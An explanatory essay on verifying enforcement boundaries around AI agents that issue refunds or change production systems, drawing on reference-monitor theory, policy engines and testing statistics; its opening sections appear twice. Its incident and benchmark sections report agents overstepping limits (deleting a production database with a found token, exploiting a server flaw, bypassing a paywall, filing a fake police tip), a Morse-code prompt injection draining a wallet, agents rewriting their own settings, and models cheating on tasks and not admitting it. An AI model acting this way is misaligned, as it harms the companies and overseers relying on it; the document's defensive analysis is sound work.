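# Verifying the enforcement boundary around AI agents that make payments or change production systems

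## What an enforcement boundary is

An AI agent is a language model in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model proposes. An enforcement boundary is everything outside the model that decides whether a proposed action takes effect and enforces that decision. It can be a single spending rule in front of a payment service, or it can combine such rules with locked-down servers and passwords that are never given to the model. Companies need boundaries because agents now issue refunds, sign transfers, delete storage volumes and reconfigure running equipment. Verifying a boundary means producing evidence that it works whatever the model proposes.

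This section uses two invented agents as examples. The first, a refund agent, works for an online retailer. It reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends refund requests to the retailer's card payment processor. Strangers write much of the text that its model reads, and the retailer may never recover money refunded by mistake.

The cloud operations agent maintains a company's rented servers, databases and storage. It restarts services, adds capacity, changes configurations and deletes unused storage volumes, mostly by running commands in a shell, the text interface to an operating system. One bad command can take the company's service offline or destroy data.

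### From text to effect

A language model produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, puts it. The guide describes the agent loop in five steps:

1. The developer's program sends the model a message together with a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls, each a structured request for one action.
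3. The program runs the tools.
4. The program sends the results back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The cycle repeats for as long as the model keeps asking for tools.

A tool call is a short record. The example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* contains an identifier, the tool's name and the inputs. For the refund agent, the inputs might be an order number and an amount of $80.

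At this point no money has moved. The surrounding software still has to read the record and send the payment company a request with a credential, which is a secret key or token that identifies the retailer. If the model only writes "I have refunded your $80", the customer gets nothing. The payment company acts on the credential and doesn't know about the model, so a program that holds the key can move the money whether or not a model is involved. The place to intervene is therefore between the proposal and the use of the credential.

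Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers rather than on the deploying company's machines. The company's program normally receives the call and its result together, so a check inside the company's own loop comes too late to stop the call.

Enforcement designs differ in what happens between an agent proposing an action and that action taking effect. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends each call, works out the state that would result, and checks that state against the policy. The monitor then either lets the call run or discards it and informs the agent. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lets a shell command run first, but in a disposable layer over the file system and with its network requests stopped at a proxy. The changes become permanent only if the policy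 permits them. *Kairos* (2026) adds the option of holding an effect and releasing it later, which suits cases where neither allowing nor blocking it immediately is safe. The disposable layer fits the cloud operations agent well. It helps little with refunds, because a payment can't be rehearsed on someone else's system, so the boundary has to allow, block or hold the request before it is sent.

### Anderson's three requirements

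The standard for such a checkpoint comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run his own programs. An agent tricked by an attacker is in much the same position. Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured.

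A checker that the agent can rewrite gives no protection. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three coding agents that run in a developer's terminal. In the most permissive mode, each agent wrote to its own settings file in all five trials, so it could also change any limit stored there. The experiment did not show that the programs then adopt the changed settings.

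Gemini CLI also has a check that some actions bypass. Its file tool blocks writes outside the project folder, but in all five runs with a live model, the model wrote the file there anyway using a shell command, in four cases after the file tool had blocked it. Anderson had already argued that any program exempt from such a check becomes part of the security apparatus, and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

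Anderson's example of a system that failed the smallness requirement was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell mainframes. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely. It also failed the other requirements. It suspended memory checks for most of its own work on a user's behalf, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) makes "small enough" stricter by requiring that it be possible to prove the mechanism correct.

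### The parts of a boundary

Anderson's monitor checked who was requesting an object, which object it was, and whether the request was to read, write or execute it. Checking a refund also requires the amount, the order and perhaps the total refunded so far that day. A boundary around an agent therefore has several parts. One commercial product with these parts is Policy in AgentCore, which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, made generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's tutorial, *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, shows how to build a refund tool.

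The tool call arrives at a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. An adapter, the code that translates a raw call into the terms of the policy, turns it into a query with fixed fields. In AWS's scheme, these are who is asking, which operation they want, through which gateway, and under what conditions. Mistakes in this translation are easy to make and hard to notice. Suppose someone writing a rule entered a $1,000 limit as 100,000, thinking in cents, while the tool read the amount in dollars. The boundary would allow a $99,999 refund, and the log would show a correct decision. Translation is much harder for the cloud operations agent, since a single shell command can start a script that does almost anything. Sistla and colleagues infer the actions from the operating-system calls that the command makes. If a script reads one file and then writes another, their software cautiously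 assumes that data flowed between the two.

The policy is the set of written rules. The tutorial's policy has one rule, written in AWS's policy language Cedar, which permits refunds below $1,000. The decision engine checks the translated call against the policy and returns allow or deny, or, in some designs, hold. In the tutorial, it allows a $500 refund and denies a $2,000 refund.

This rule checks each call separately, so it would allow twenty refunds of $999. To stop them, the engine needs a stored history of earlier calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that keep a running total under a budget or require an earlier approval, within a single session. A retailer that wanted to cap the whole day's refunds would have to store the total somewhere that persists after the session ends. The cloud agent's monitor also needs a history. In an example from Sistla and colleagues,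 an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory, and then repeats the same upload command. The monitor must allow the first upload and deny the second.

The last part of the boundary is the point that executes or refuses the action. AWS gives the gateway its own role, with permission to invoke the tools and read stored secrets, so the credential can stay with the boundary. A refusal prevents the action only if the agent has no other copy of the credential. The model must also be told about the refusal, or the agent will carry on as if the action had succeeded and tell the customer that it did. *Kairos* makes this point about held effects.

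Together these parts belong to the trusted computing base: all components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" is no compliment here. It marks the places where a single fault can undo everything. Sistla and colleagues list theirs:

- the kernel of the host operating system
- the layer that traces system calls
- the driver for the disposable file layer
- the network proxy
- the code that infers actions
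- the proof checker Lean, with its compiler and runtime

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives a shorter list: the monitor, the points that intercept actions, and the policy. Both lists leave out the model. Whether the software that runs the agent's loop also stays out depends on which keys it can read. If the refund agent's loop program can read the payment credential, it is in the trusted computing base, no matter how carefully the gateway has been verified. Anderson's concept also relies on other measures to identify users, protect the premises and communication lines, and keep the hardware working.

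### What "independently of the model" means

A boundary checks actions independently of the model when its guarantee holds for every action the model could propose, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about the model's intentions or skill. David and colleagues state this as a theorem, written with security-testing agents in mind but general in form. For any finite sequence P of proposed actions, the part that the monitor lets through, Run(P), satisfies the policy.

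The proof considers one action at a time. The history starts empty, which breaks no rule. Suppose the history so far satisfies the policy and the agent proposes another action. If the monitor denies the action, the history doesn't change. The monitor allows the action only if the history would still satisfy the policy with that action added. So no action can turn a compliant history into a violation. For example, if refunds are capped at a total of $1,000 and the agent has already refunded $900, the monitor denies a $150 refund, which leaves the total at $900, and would then allow a $100 refund. The total can't exceed $1,000 however many refunds the agent proposes, in whatever order, and whether it acts on its own initiative or on an attacker's instructions.

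The argument works because the decision depends only on the proposed action, the stored history and the policy, not on the model's reasons for the action. The theorem therefore covers well-meaning agents, agents that follow hidden instructions from a web page, and agents that training has made deceptive. David and colleagues have checked the core of the theory in Lean.

A second language model that reviews the first one's actions gives a weaker guarantee. Such a reviewer can judge intent, as Sistla and colleagues grant, but it is probabilistic and can be manipulated through the text it reads. Testing can show how often it caught the attacks that testers tried, but can't support a claim about every possible P. A rule in the agent's own prompt is weaker still, because it works only if the model obeys it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that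 5 of 14 policy layers in production systems worked this way.

The theorem holds only if every action reaches the monitor before it takes effect and the adapter describes each action truthfully. Even then, it does not show that an allowed action is justified. An $80 refund to a customer who lied about a broken lamp can still be within the cap. The proof alone also cannot show that the agent is useful, because a monitor that refuses every action satisfies the theorem.

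### Failing closed

A check can fail because the engine crashes, the database with the day's total stops responding, or an order number matches no order. A boundary fails closed if it denies the action whenever the check errs, times out or lacks data. A related principle applies when the check works but no rule covers the action. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, held that systems should base access on permission rather than exclusion. The AWS product follows this principle and denies any action that no rule permits. The simplified policy in the upload example of Sistla and colleagues allows actions that match no rule, so its author must think of every dangerous case.

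Li and colleagues tested whether Claude Code and Codex CLI fail closed when their built-in reviewing models don't return a usable reply. They fed each program five kinds of bad reply, including malformed text, an empty message and a dropped connection. In all ten cases, the program blocked the action after one to three minutes of retries.

When a boundary fails closed, a customer may wait longer for a refund, but in cloud operations the harm can be much greater. If an outage also takes down the policy engine, the boundary will block the restart that would have ended the outage. The usual principle of failing closed still seems right to me as a default for agents, but an authorised person needs a separate way to act.

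## What an enforcement boundary is

An AI agent is a language model in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model proposes. An enforcement boundary is everything outside the model that decides whether a proposed action takes effect and enforces that decision. It can be a single spending rule applied to requests before they reach a payment service, or a combination of such rules with locked-down servers and passwords kept from the model. Companies need boundaries because agents now issue refunds, sign transfers, delete storage volumes and reconfigure running equipment. Verifying a boundary means producing evidence that it works whatever the model proposes.

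Two invented agents serve as examples. The first, a refund agent, works for an online retailer. It reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and asks the retailer's card payment processor to send money back. Strangers write much of the text its model reads, and the retailer may never recover a wrong refund.

The cloud operations agent maintains a company's rented servers, databases and storage. It restarts services, adds capacity, changes configurations and deletes unused storage volumes, mostly by running commands in a shell, the text interface to an operating system. A bad command can take the company's service offline or destroy data.

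### From text to effect

A language model produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, puts it. The guide describes the agent loop in five steps:

1. The developer's program sends the model a message together with a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls, each a structured request for one action.
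3. The program runs the tools.
4. The program sends the results back to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The cycle repeats for as long as the model keeps asking for tools.

A tool call is a short record. The example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has an identifier, the name of the tool and the inputs. For the refund agent, the inputs might be an order number and an amount of $80.

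At this point no money has moved. The surrounding software still has to read the record and send a request to the payment company. The request must include a credential, which is a secret key or token that identifies the retailer. The payment company acts on the credential, whether or not a model was involved. If the model writes "I have refunded your $80" but no program sends a request with the credential, the customer gets nothing. The place to intervene is therefore between the proposal and the use of the credential.

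That place is sometimes outside the deploying company's machines. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. For these tools, the company's program normally receives the call and its result together, so a check inside the company's loop comes too late to block the call.

Designers use the gap between proposal and effect in different ways. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the monitor suspends the call, works out the state that would follow, and tests that state against the policy. It then either lets the call run or discards it and informs the agent. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lets a shell command run first, but in a disposable layer over the file system and with its network requests stopped at a proxy. The changes become permanent only if the policy permits them. *Kairos* (2026)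 adds the option of holding an effect and releasing it later, which suits cases where neither allowing nor blocking it immediately is safe. The disposable layer fits the cloud operations agent well, but it helps little with refunds because nobody can test a payment on someone else's system beforehand. For refunds, the boundary has to allow, block or hold the request before it leaves.

### Anderson's three requirements

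The standard for such a checkpoint comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run his own programs. An agent that an attacker has tricked is in much the same position. Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured.

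A checker that the agent can rewrite gives no protection. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested three coding agents that run in a developer's terminal (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI). In the most permissive mode, each agent wrote to its own settings file in all five trials. The experiment did not show that the programs then adopt the changed settings, but an agent that can write to this file can edit any limit stored there.

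Gemini CLI also has a check that some actions bypass. Its file tool refuses to write outside the project folder, but in all five runs with a live model, the model used a shell command to write the file outside the folder. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had refused. Anderson had concluded that any program exempt from such a check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

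Anderson used GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell mainframes, as an example of a system that was not small enough. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely. It also failed the other requirements. Most of it ran in a privileged state with the memory checks switched off, and testers had broken into it more than once. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) makes "small enough" stricter by requiring that the mechanism can be proved correct.

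### The parts of a boundary

Anderson's monitor used information about who was making a request, which object it was for, and whether it was to read, write or execute that object. Checking a refund takes more information, such as the amount, the order, and perhaps the total refunded since morning. A boundary around an agent therefore has several parts, which a commercial product from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, illustrates. The product became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's tutorial, *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, builds a refund tool.

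The tool call arrives at a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. Code called an adapter translates the raw call into the policy's terms, as a request with fixed fields. In AWS's scheme, the fields are the requester, the operation, the gateway, and the conditions. Mistakes at this step are easy to make and hard to notice. If whoever writes a rule enters a $1,000 limit as 100,000, thinking in cents, but the tool reads the amount in dollars, the boundary will allow a $99,999 refund and record that it was within the limit.

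The adapter's job is much harder for the cloud operations agent, since a single shell command can start a script that does almost anything. Sistla and colleagues infer the actions from the operating-system calls the command makes. If a script reads one file and then writes another, they conservatively assume that data flowed from the first to the second.

The policy is the set of written rules. The tutorial's policy has one rule, which permits refunds below $1,000 and is written in Cedar, AWS's policy language. The decision engine checks the translated call against the policy and returns allow, deny, or, in some designs, hold. It allows the tutorial's $500 refund and denies the $2,000 one.

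This rule checks each call separately, so it would allow twenty refunds of $999. The engine needs a stored history to stop them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that, within a single session, keep a running total under a budget or require an earlier approval. A retailer that wanted to cap the whole day's refunds would have to keep the total somewhere that outlasts the session. The cloud agent's monitor also needs a history. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then issues the same upload command again. The monitor must allow the first upload and deny the second, although the two commands are identical.

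The last part is the point that executes the action or refuses it. AWS gives the gateway its own role, with permission to invoke the tools and read stored secrets, so the credential can stay with the boundary. A refusal prevents the action only if the agent has no other copy of the credential. The boundary must also report the refusal to the model, as *Kairos* points out for held effects, or the agent will continue as if the action had succeeded and tell the customer that it did.

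All these parts belong to the trusted computing base: the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" is no compliment here. It marks the places where a single fault can undo everything. Sistla and colleagues list theirs:

- the kernel of the host operating system
- the layer that traces system calls
- the driver for the disposable file layer
- the network proxy
- the code that infers actions
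- the proof checker Lean, with its compiler and runtime

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives a shorter list: the monitor, the points that intercept actions, and the policy. Both lists leave out the model. Whether the software that runs the agent's loop is in the trusted computing base depends on which keys it can read. If the refund agent's loop software can read the payment credential, it is in the trusted computing base, however carefully someone has verified the gateway. Anderson also assumed that other mechanisms identify users, protect the premises and communication lines, and keep the hardware working.

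### What "independently of the model" means

A boundary checks actions independently of the model when its guarantee holds for every action the model could propose, with no assumptions about the model's intentions or skill. David and colleagues state this as a theorem, written with security-testing agents in mind but general in form. For any finite sequence of proposed actions P, the part that the monitor lets through, Run(P), satisfies the policy.

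The proof considers one action at a time. The history starts empty and breaks no rule. Suppose the history so far complies with the policy and the agent proposes another action. If the monitor denies the action, the history doesn't change. The monitor allows the action only if the history would still comply with the action added. So no action can turn a compliant history into a violation. For example, if refunds are capped at $1,000 and $900 has already been refunded, the monitor denies a $150 refund but then allows a $100 one. The total can't exceed $1,000 however many refunds the agent proposes, in any order, even if an attacker is instructing it.

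The argument works because the decision depends only on the proposed action, the stored history and the policy, not on the model's reasons for the action. The theorem therefore covers an agent that follows hidden instructions from a web page or one that training has made deceptive. David and colleagues checked the proof in Lean.

A second language model that reviews the first one's actions gives weaker assurance. Sistla and colleagues grant that such reviewers can judge intent, but the reviewers are still probabilistic and can be manipulated through the text they read. Testing one can show how often it caught the attacks tried, but cannot support a claim about every possible P. A rule in the agent's own prompt is weaker still, because it works only if the model obeys it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that 5 of 14 policy layers in production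 systems work this way.

The theorem holds only if every action reaches the monitor before it takes effect and the adapter describes each action accurately. Even then, it does not show that a permitted action is the right one. For example, an $80 refund to a customer who lied about a broken lamp can still fall within a refund cap. The proof also does not show that the agent can still do useful work, because a monitor that refuses every action satisfies the theorem.

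### Failing closed

A check can fail because the engine crashes, the database with the day's total stops responding, or an order number matches no order. A boundary fails closed if it denies the action whenever the check hits an error, times out or lacks data. A related principle applies when everything works but no rule covers the action. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that systems should base access on permission rather than exclusion. The AWS product follows this principle and denies any action that no rule permits. The simplified policy in the upload example from Sistla and colleagues allows actions that match no rule, so its author must think of every dangerous case.

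Li and colleagues tested how Claude Code and Codex CLI respond when the model they use to approve actions fails. They replaced the model's answer with five kinds of failure, including malformed text, an empty message and a dropped connection. Both tools blocked the action for all five kinds of failure, after one to three minutes of retries.

When a boundary fails closed on a refund, the customer has to wait. The consequences can be much worse in cloud operations. If an outage also takes down the policy engine, a boundary that fails closed will block the restart that would have ended the outage. Failing closed is still the sensible default for an agent, provided that an authorised person has a separate way to act.

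### Four questions for a verifier

Whoever has to judge a boundary, whether as its builder, an auditor or a customer, must answer four questions.

- Are the rules right? The engine enforces whatever someone wrote, including a limit in the wrong unit. David and colleagues place errors in writing the policy outside their theorem.
- Does every action pass the check? Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 routes from a model's decision to an effect. By their analysis, five of these escape every control placed outside the operating system's kernel, among them jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler and processes that keep running after the call has ended. Their experiments exercised four of the 15. Claims of full coverage deserve a recount: *Governed MCP* (2026) withdraws an earlier figure of 100% after a new measurement found 43 of 59 paths under control.
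- Does the engine decide as the rules require? If the engine is small enough, a mathematical proof can settle this for all inputs at once.
- Does the built system behave that way under faults and attack? Anderson wanted a demonstration that the implementation matches the proven design, and put little faith in hired attackers as a substitute. If they fail to break in, he wrote, the security of the system is simply unknown.

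## Why the model cannot be its own safeguard

A company can't replace an enforcement boundary by choosing a good model and telling it what not to do, as four incidents in 2026 show. Sometimes the agent made a mistake, once an attacker supplied the instructions, and in other cases the agent got around an obstacle to finish its task. The best models now break the rules in fewer than one run in a hundred on a public test. Even so, it is very hard to show by testing that a model is reliable enough for actions where failures are rare but very damaging.

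### Four incidents

PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms, lost its production database on Friday, April 24. Later retellings differ, so this paragraph follows the founder Crane's own account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It needed an API token to do that and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's tokens allowed every operation. A single request deleted the production volume in nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the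 same volume, so the request deleted those too, and the newest remaining backup was three months old. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

The request would have failed if the token had worked only for domains, or if Railway had required a person to confirm the deletion through a channel the agent couldn't use. Crane now demands such confirmation from vendors like Railway. A check on Cursor's own tools might not have helped, because the agent sent the request straight to Railway with curl, a general-purpose command. The written instructions didn't help. The rule the agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume isn't a git command.

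When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but the agent generated this explanation after the event, and it is not a record of why the agent acted. Models' accounts of their own conduct are unreliable in general. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

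In February, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away most of its money by mistake. It ran its own social media account and could spend from a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone's approval. A stranger asked it for a small donation, and it sent him its entire holding of one token. Its developer blamed a restart that left the agent without a record of what the wallet contained. Press reports valued the transfer at about $250,000 to $440,000 based on the token's quoted price, though selling so many tokens might have brought in less. A cap on single transfers, enforced by the wallet software, would have stopped the payment regardless of what the agent's records showed.

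On May 4 an attacker took money from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on X, without stealing a key or breaking into a server. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok reportedly translated it into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and sent the tokens. The attacker had first given Grok's wallet a membership token that reportedly widened its transfer rights, though CryptoSlate doubts that this explains everything. The original message is gone, so nobody can check its exact wording. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. About 80% of the money came back, according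 to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*.

Translating Morse code is harmless, and Bankrbot treated the command like any other. The system lacked a check on who had authorised the payment. A chatbot that answers strangers in public will repeat what they write, so its posts are not evidence that the wallet's owner wants to pay anyone. A wallet that required the owner's signature for a new recipient, or for any large sum, would have blocked the payment.

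No attacker took part in the actions that Anthropic disclosed on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool that fetches web pages

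Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) summarises the individual cases. Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file for a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map. When Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool it needed on a university's server, it found a script there that returned any file on request. It used the script to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and ran commands on the server. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026) describes how Claude requested a token and retrieved vote counts that the state of Georgia normally sells. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping."

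In the case that drew the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not mention forms in general. On July 18 it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic did not discover this until September 28. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, also reports that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form. The department processed none of them.

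A gateway on the agents' outgoing web traffic could have stopped most of these actions by denying form submissions that the task did not require and any request carrying a credential the company had not issued to the agent. The requests to the university server would have been harder to stop, because the agent had a good reason to contact it and a request that exploits a flaw can look like an ordinary one. Only a short list of permitted addresses and inputs would have helped there.

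### Three causes, one check

Lobstar Wilde's transfer was an honest mistake, Bankrbot made its transfer on injected instructions, and the property map case was a workaround. Other cases are harder to classify. The PocketOS agent worked around a missing credential and also guessed wrongly about what the deletion would affect. In the police tip case, Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and had no aim to mislead, but says its assessment may change. A monitor can't be expected to identify the cause before each action if investigators with full transcripts can't do so after weeks.

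An enforcement rule can block a bad action without anyone determining why the agent proposed it. Suppose a refund agent proposes to send back $4,000 on an $80 order. It may have misread a decimal point, followed instructions hidden in a customer's message, or found that a large "goodwill" payment is the quickest way to close a complaint. The tool call contains the same order number and amount in all three cases, so a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid denies it each time.

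Remedies inside the model must address each cause separately. Better record-keeping reduces errors, filters on incoming text reduce injection, and training reduces workarounds. Progress on one is little evidence of progress on the others.

Some of these causes test the boundary harder than others. An agent that makes a mistake usually does so while using the normal tool. An agent that works around restrictions tries other routes after the first refusal, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token. A payment limit inside one tool may therefore catch every accidental error and still miss an agent that tries another route, so the check has to be at the point where the payment or production change takes effect.

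### How often agents break the rules

The most recent public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a good result. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, where the task was to free up space in a shared store of software builds, an agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The cloud operations agent could easily do the same.

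The table below combines rates from Gray Swan with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column is the chance that 100 runs in a row are clean, if the runs are independent.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of 100 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 45% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.5% |
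| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.02% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | about 1 in a billion |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | practically zero |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | practically zero |

A busy agent completes far more than 100 runs. At the best model's cheating rate of 0.8%, an agent would cheat in an average of eight out of 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that it cheats in none of them is 0.992 to the power of 1,000, or about 3 in 10,000.

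These figures don't measure how often a refund agent would send bad refunds. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the 25 scenarios to measure cheating, and the headline figure averages them without weighting by how often each situation comes up at work. Many real tasks offer no tempting shortcut, which would make the rate in use lower. A run also counts the same whether the damage would be trivial or ruinous. The 0.8% doesn't cover how the model behaves when a customer is trying to trick it, because a separate benchmark covers prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

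It is an open question whether cheating on small tasks predicts behaviour on large ones. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, states that it does. InternetUA cites some supporting research by Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Those models had made a habit of cheating, so the result may not apply to one that cheats in 0.8% of runs.

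It is also doubtful that runs are independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with some 20,000 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If a company's agents read each other's work, cheating will cluster. A clean stretch of 1,000 runs is then more likely than the 3 in 10,000 calculated for independent runs, but for the same average rate, there is also more cheating on the days when it occurs. Any daily total that many agents add to therefore needs its own limit.

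Telling a model not to cheat makes it cheat less often but doesn't stop it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt listed what was prohibited and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed challenges by cheating under that prompt, and four cheated more with a warning than without one. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, so a company that monitored only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

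Other figures depend heavily on what the testers count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, about 21%, but the task was to break into a simulated network, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's safety reports, gives a rate below 0.01% for getting around restrictions. That rate is a share of individual model responses, and one run can contain hundreds of them. It also includes only the cases Anthropic's monitoring found.

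Reports from everyday use don't show how often incidents happen, because nobody knows how many runs went without one. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 incidents from public posts, none of them verified. A language model labelled 622 as destructive actions and rated 121 as severe. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic's October report also leaves out the share of runs with incidents, as well as how many incidents the company found and how many transcripts it reviewed.

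### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a company tests its agent n times and sees no failures. If each trial independently has the same unknown chance p of failure, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. If p were any higher, a clean record would be less than 5% likely.

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

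300 clean trials support a claim of at most 1 failure in 100, 3,000 support 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 support 1 in 100,000. If one of n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs roughly 474,000 trials to claim a bound of 1 in 100,000.

Even 1 in 100,000 is not especially strict. A retailer that handles two million refunds a year could still expect up to 20 bad ones, which it can probably absorb. A cloud operations agent that runs 1,000 commands a day at that failure rate would cause three or four accidents a year, and any of them might be as serious as the PocketOS incident.

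Butler and Finelli (1993) examined this problem for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Regulators wanted failure rates around one in a billion per hour of flight, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli showed that statistical models of how software improves as engineers fix its faults still require excessive testing.

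Agents are easier to test than aircraft. If a simulated refund conversation takes two minutes, 1,000 copies running in parallel can finish 300,000 conversations in ten hours. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the number of trials is therefore less of an obstacle than how well they represent real use, though it becomes a major one for much rarer events.

The formula holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, but some of the strangers who write to the refund agent will look for inputs the tests missed. In Gray Swan's November 2026 public competition, 0.3% of attempts to break the most resistant model succeeded. An attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so they may need fewer attempts. They can also reuse the worst input they find, so an average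 failure rate over ordinary conversations doesn't measure the risk they pose.

The test also has to detect each failure. If the program that grades the trials catches only half of the failures, 300,000 clean results support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 50,000, not 1 in 100,000. Those results apply only to the model, prompt and tools that were tested. After an update, the count of clean trials restarts from zero unless there is a separate argument that the change can't matter. New models come out often. Gray Swan lists four from OpenAI and Google released between November 12 and November 18 alone.

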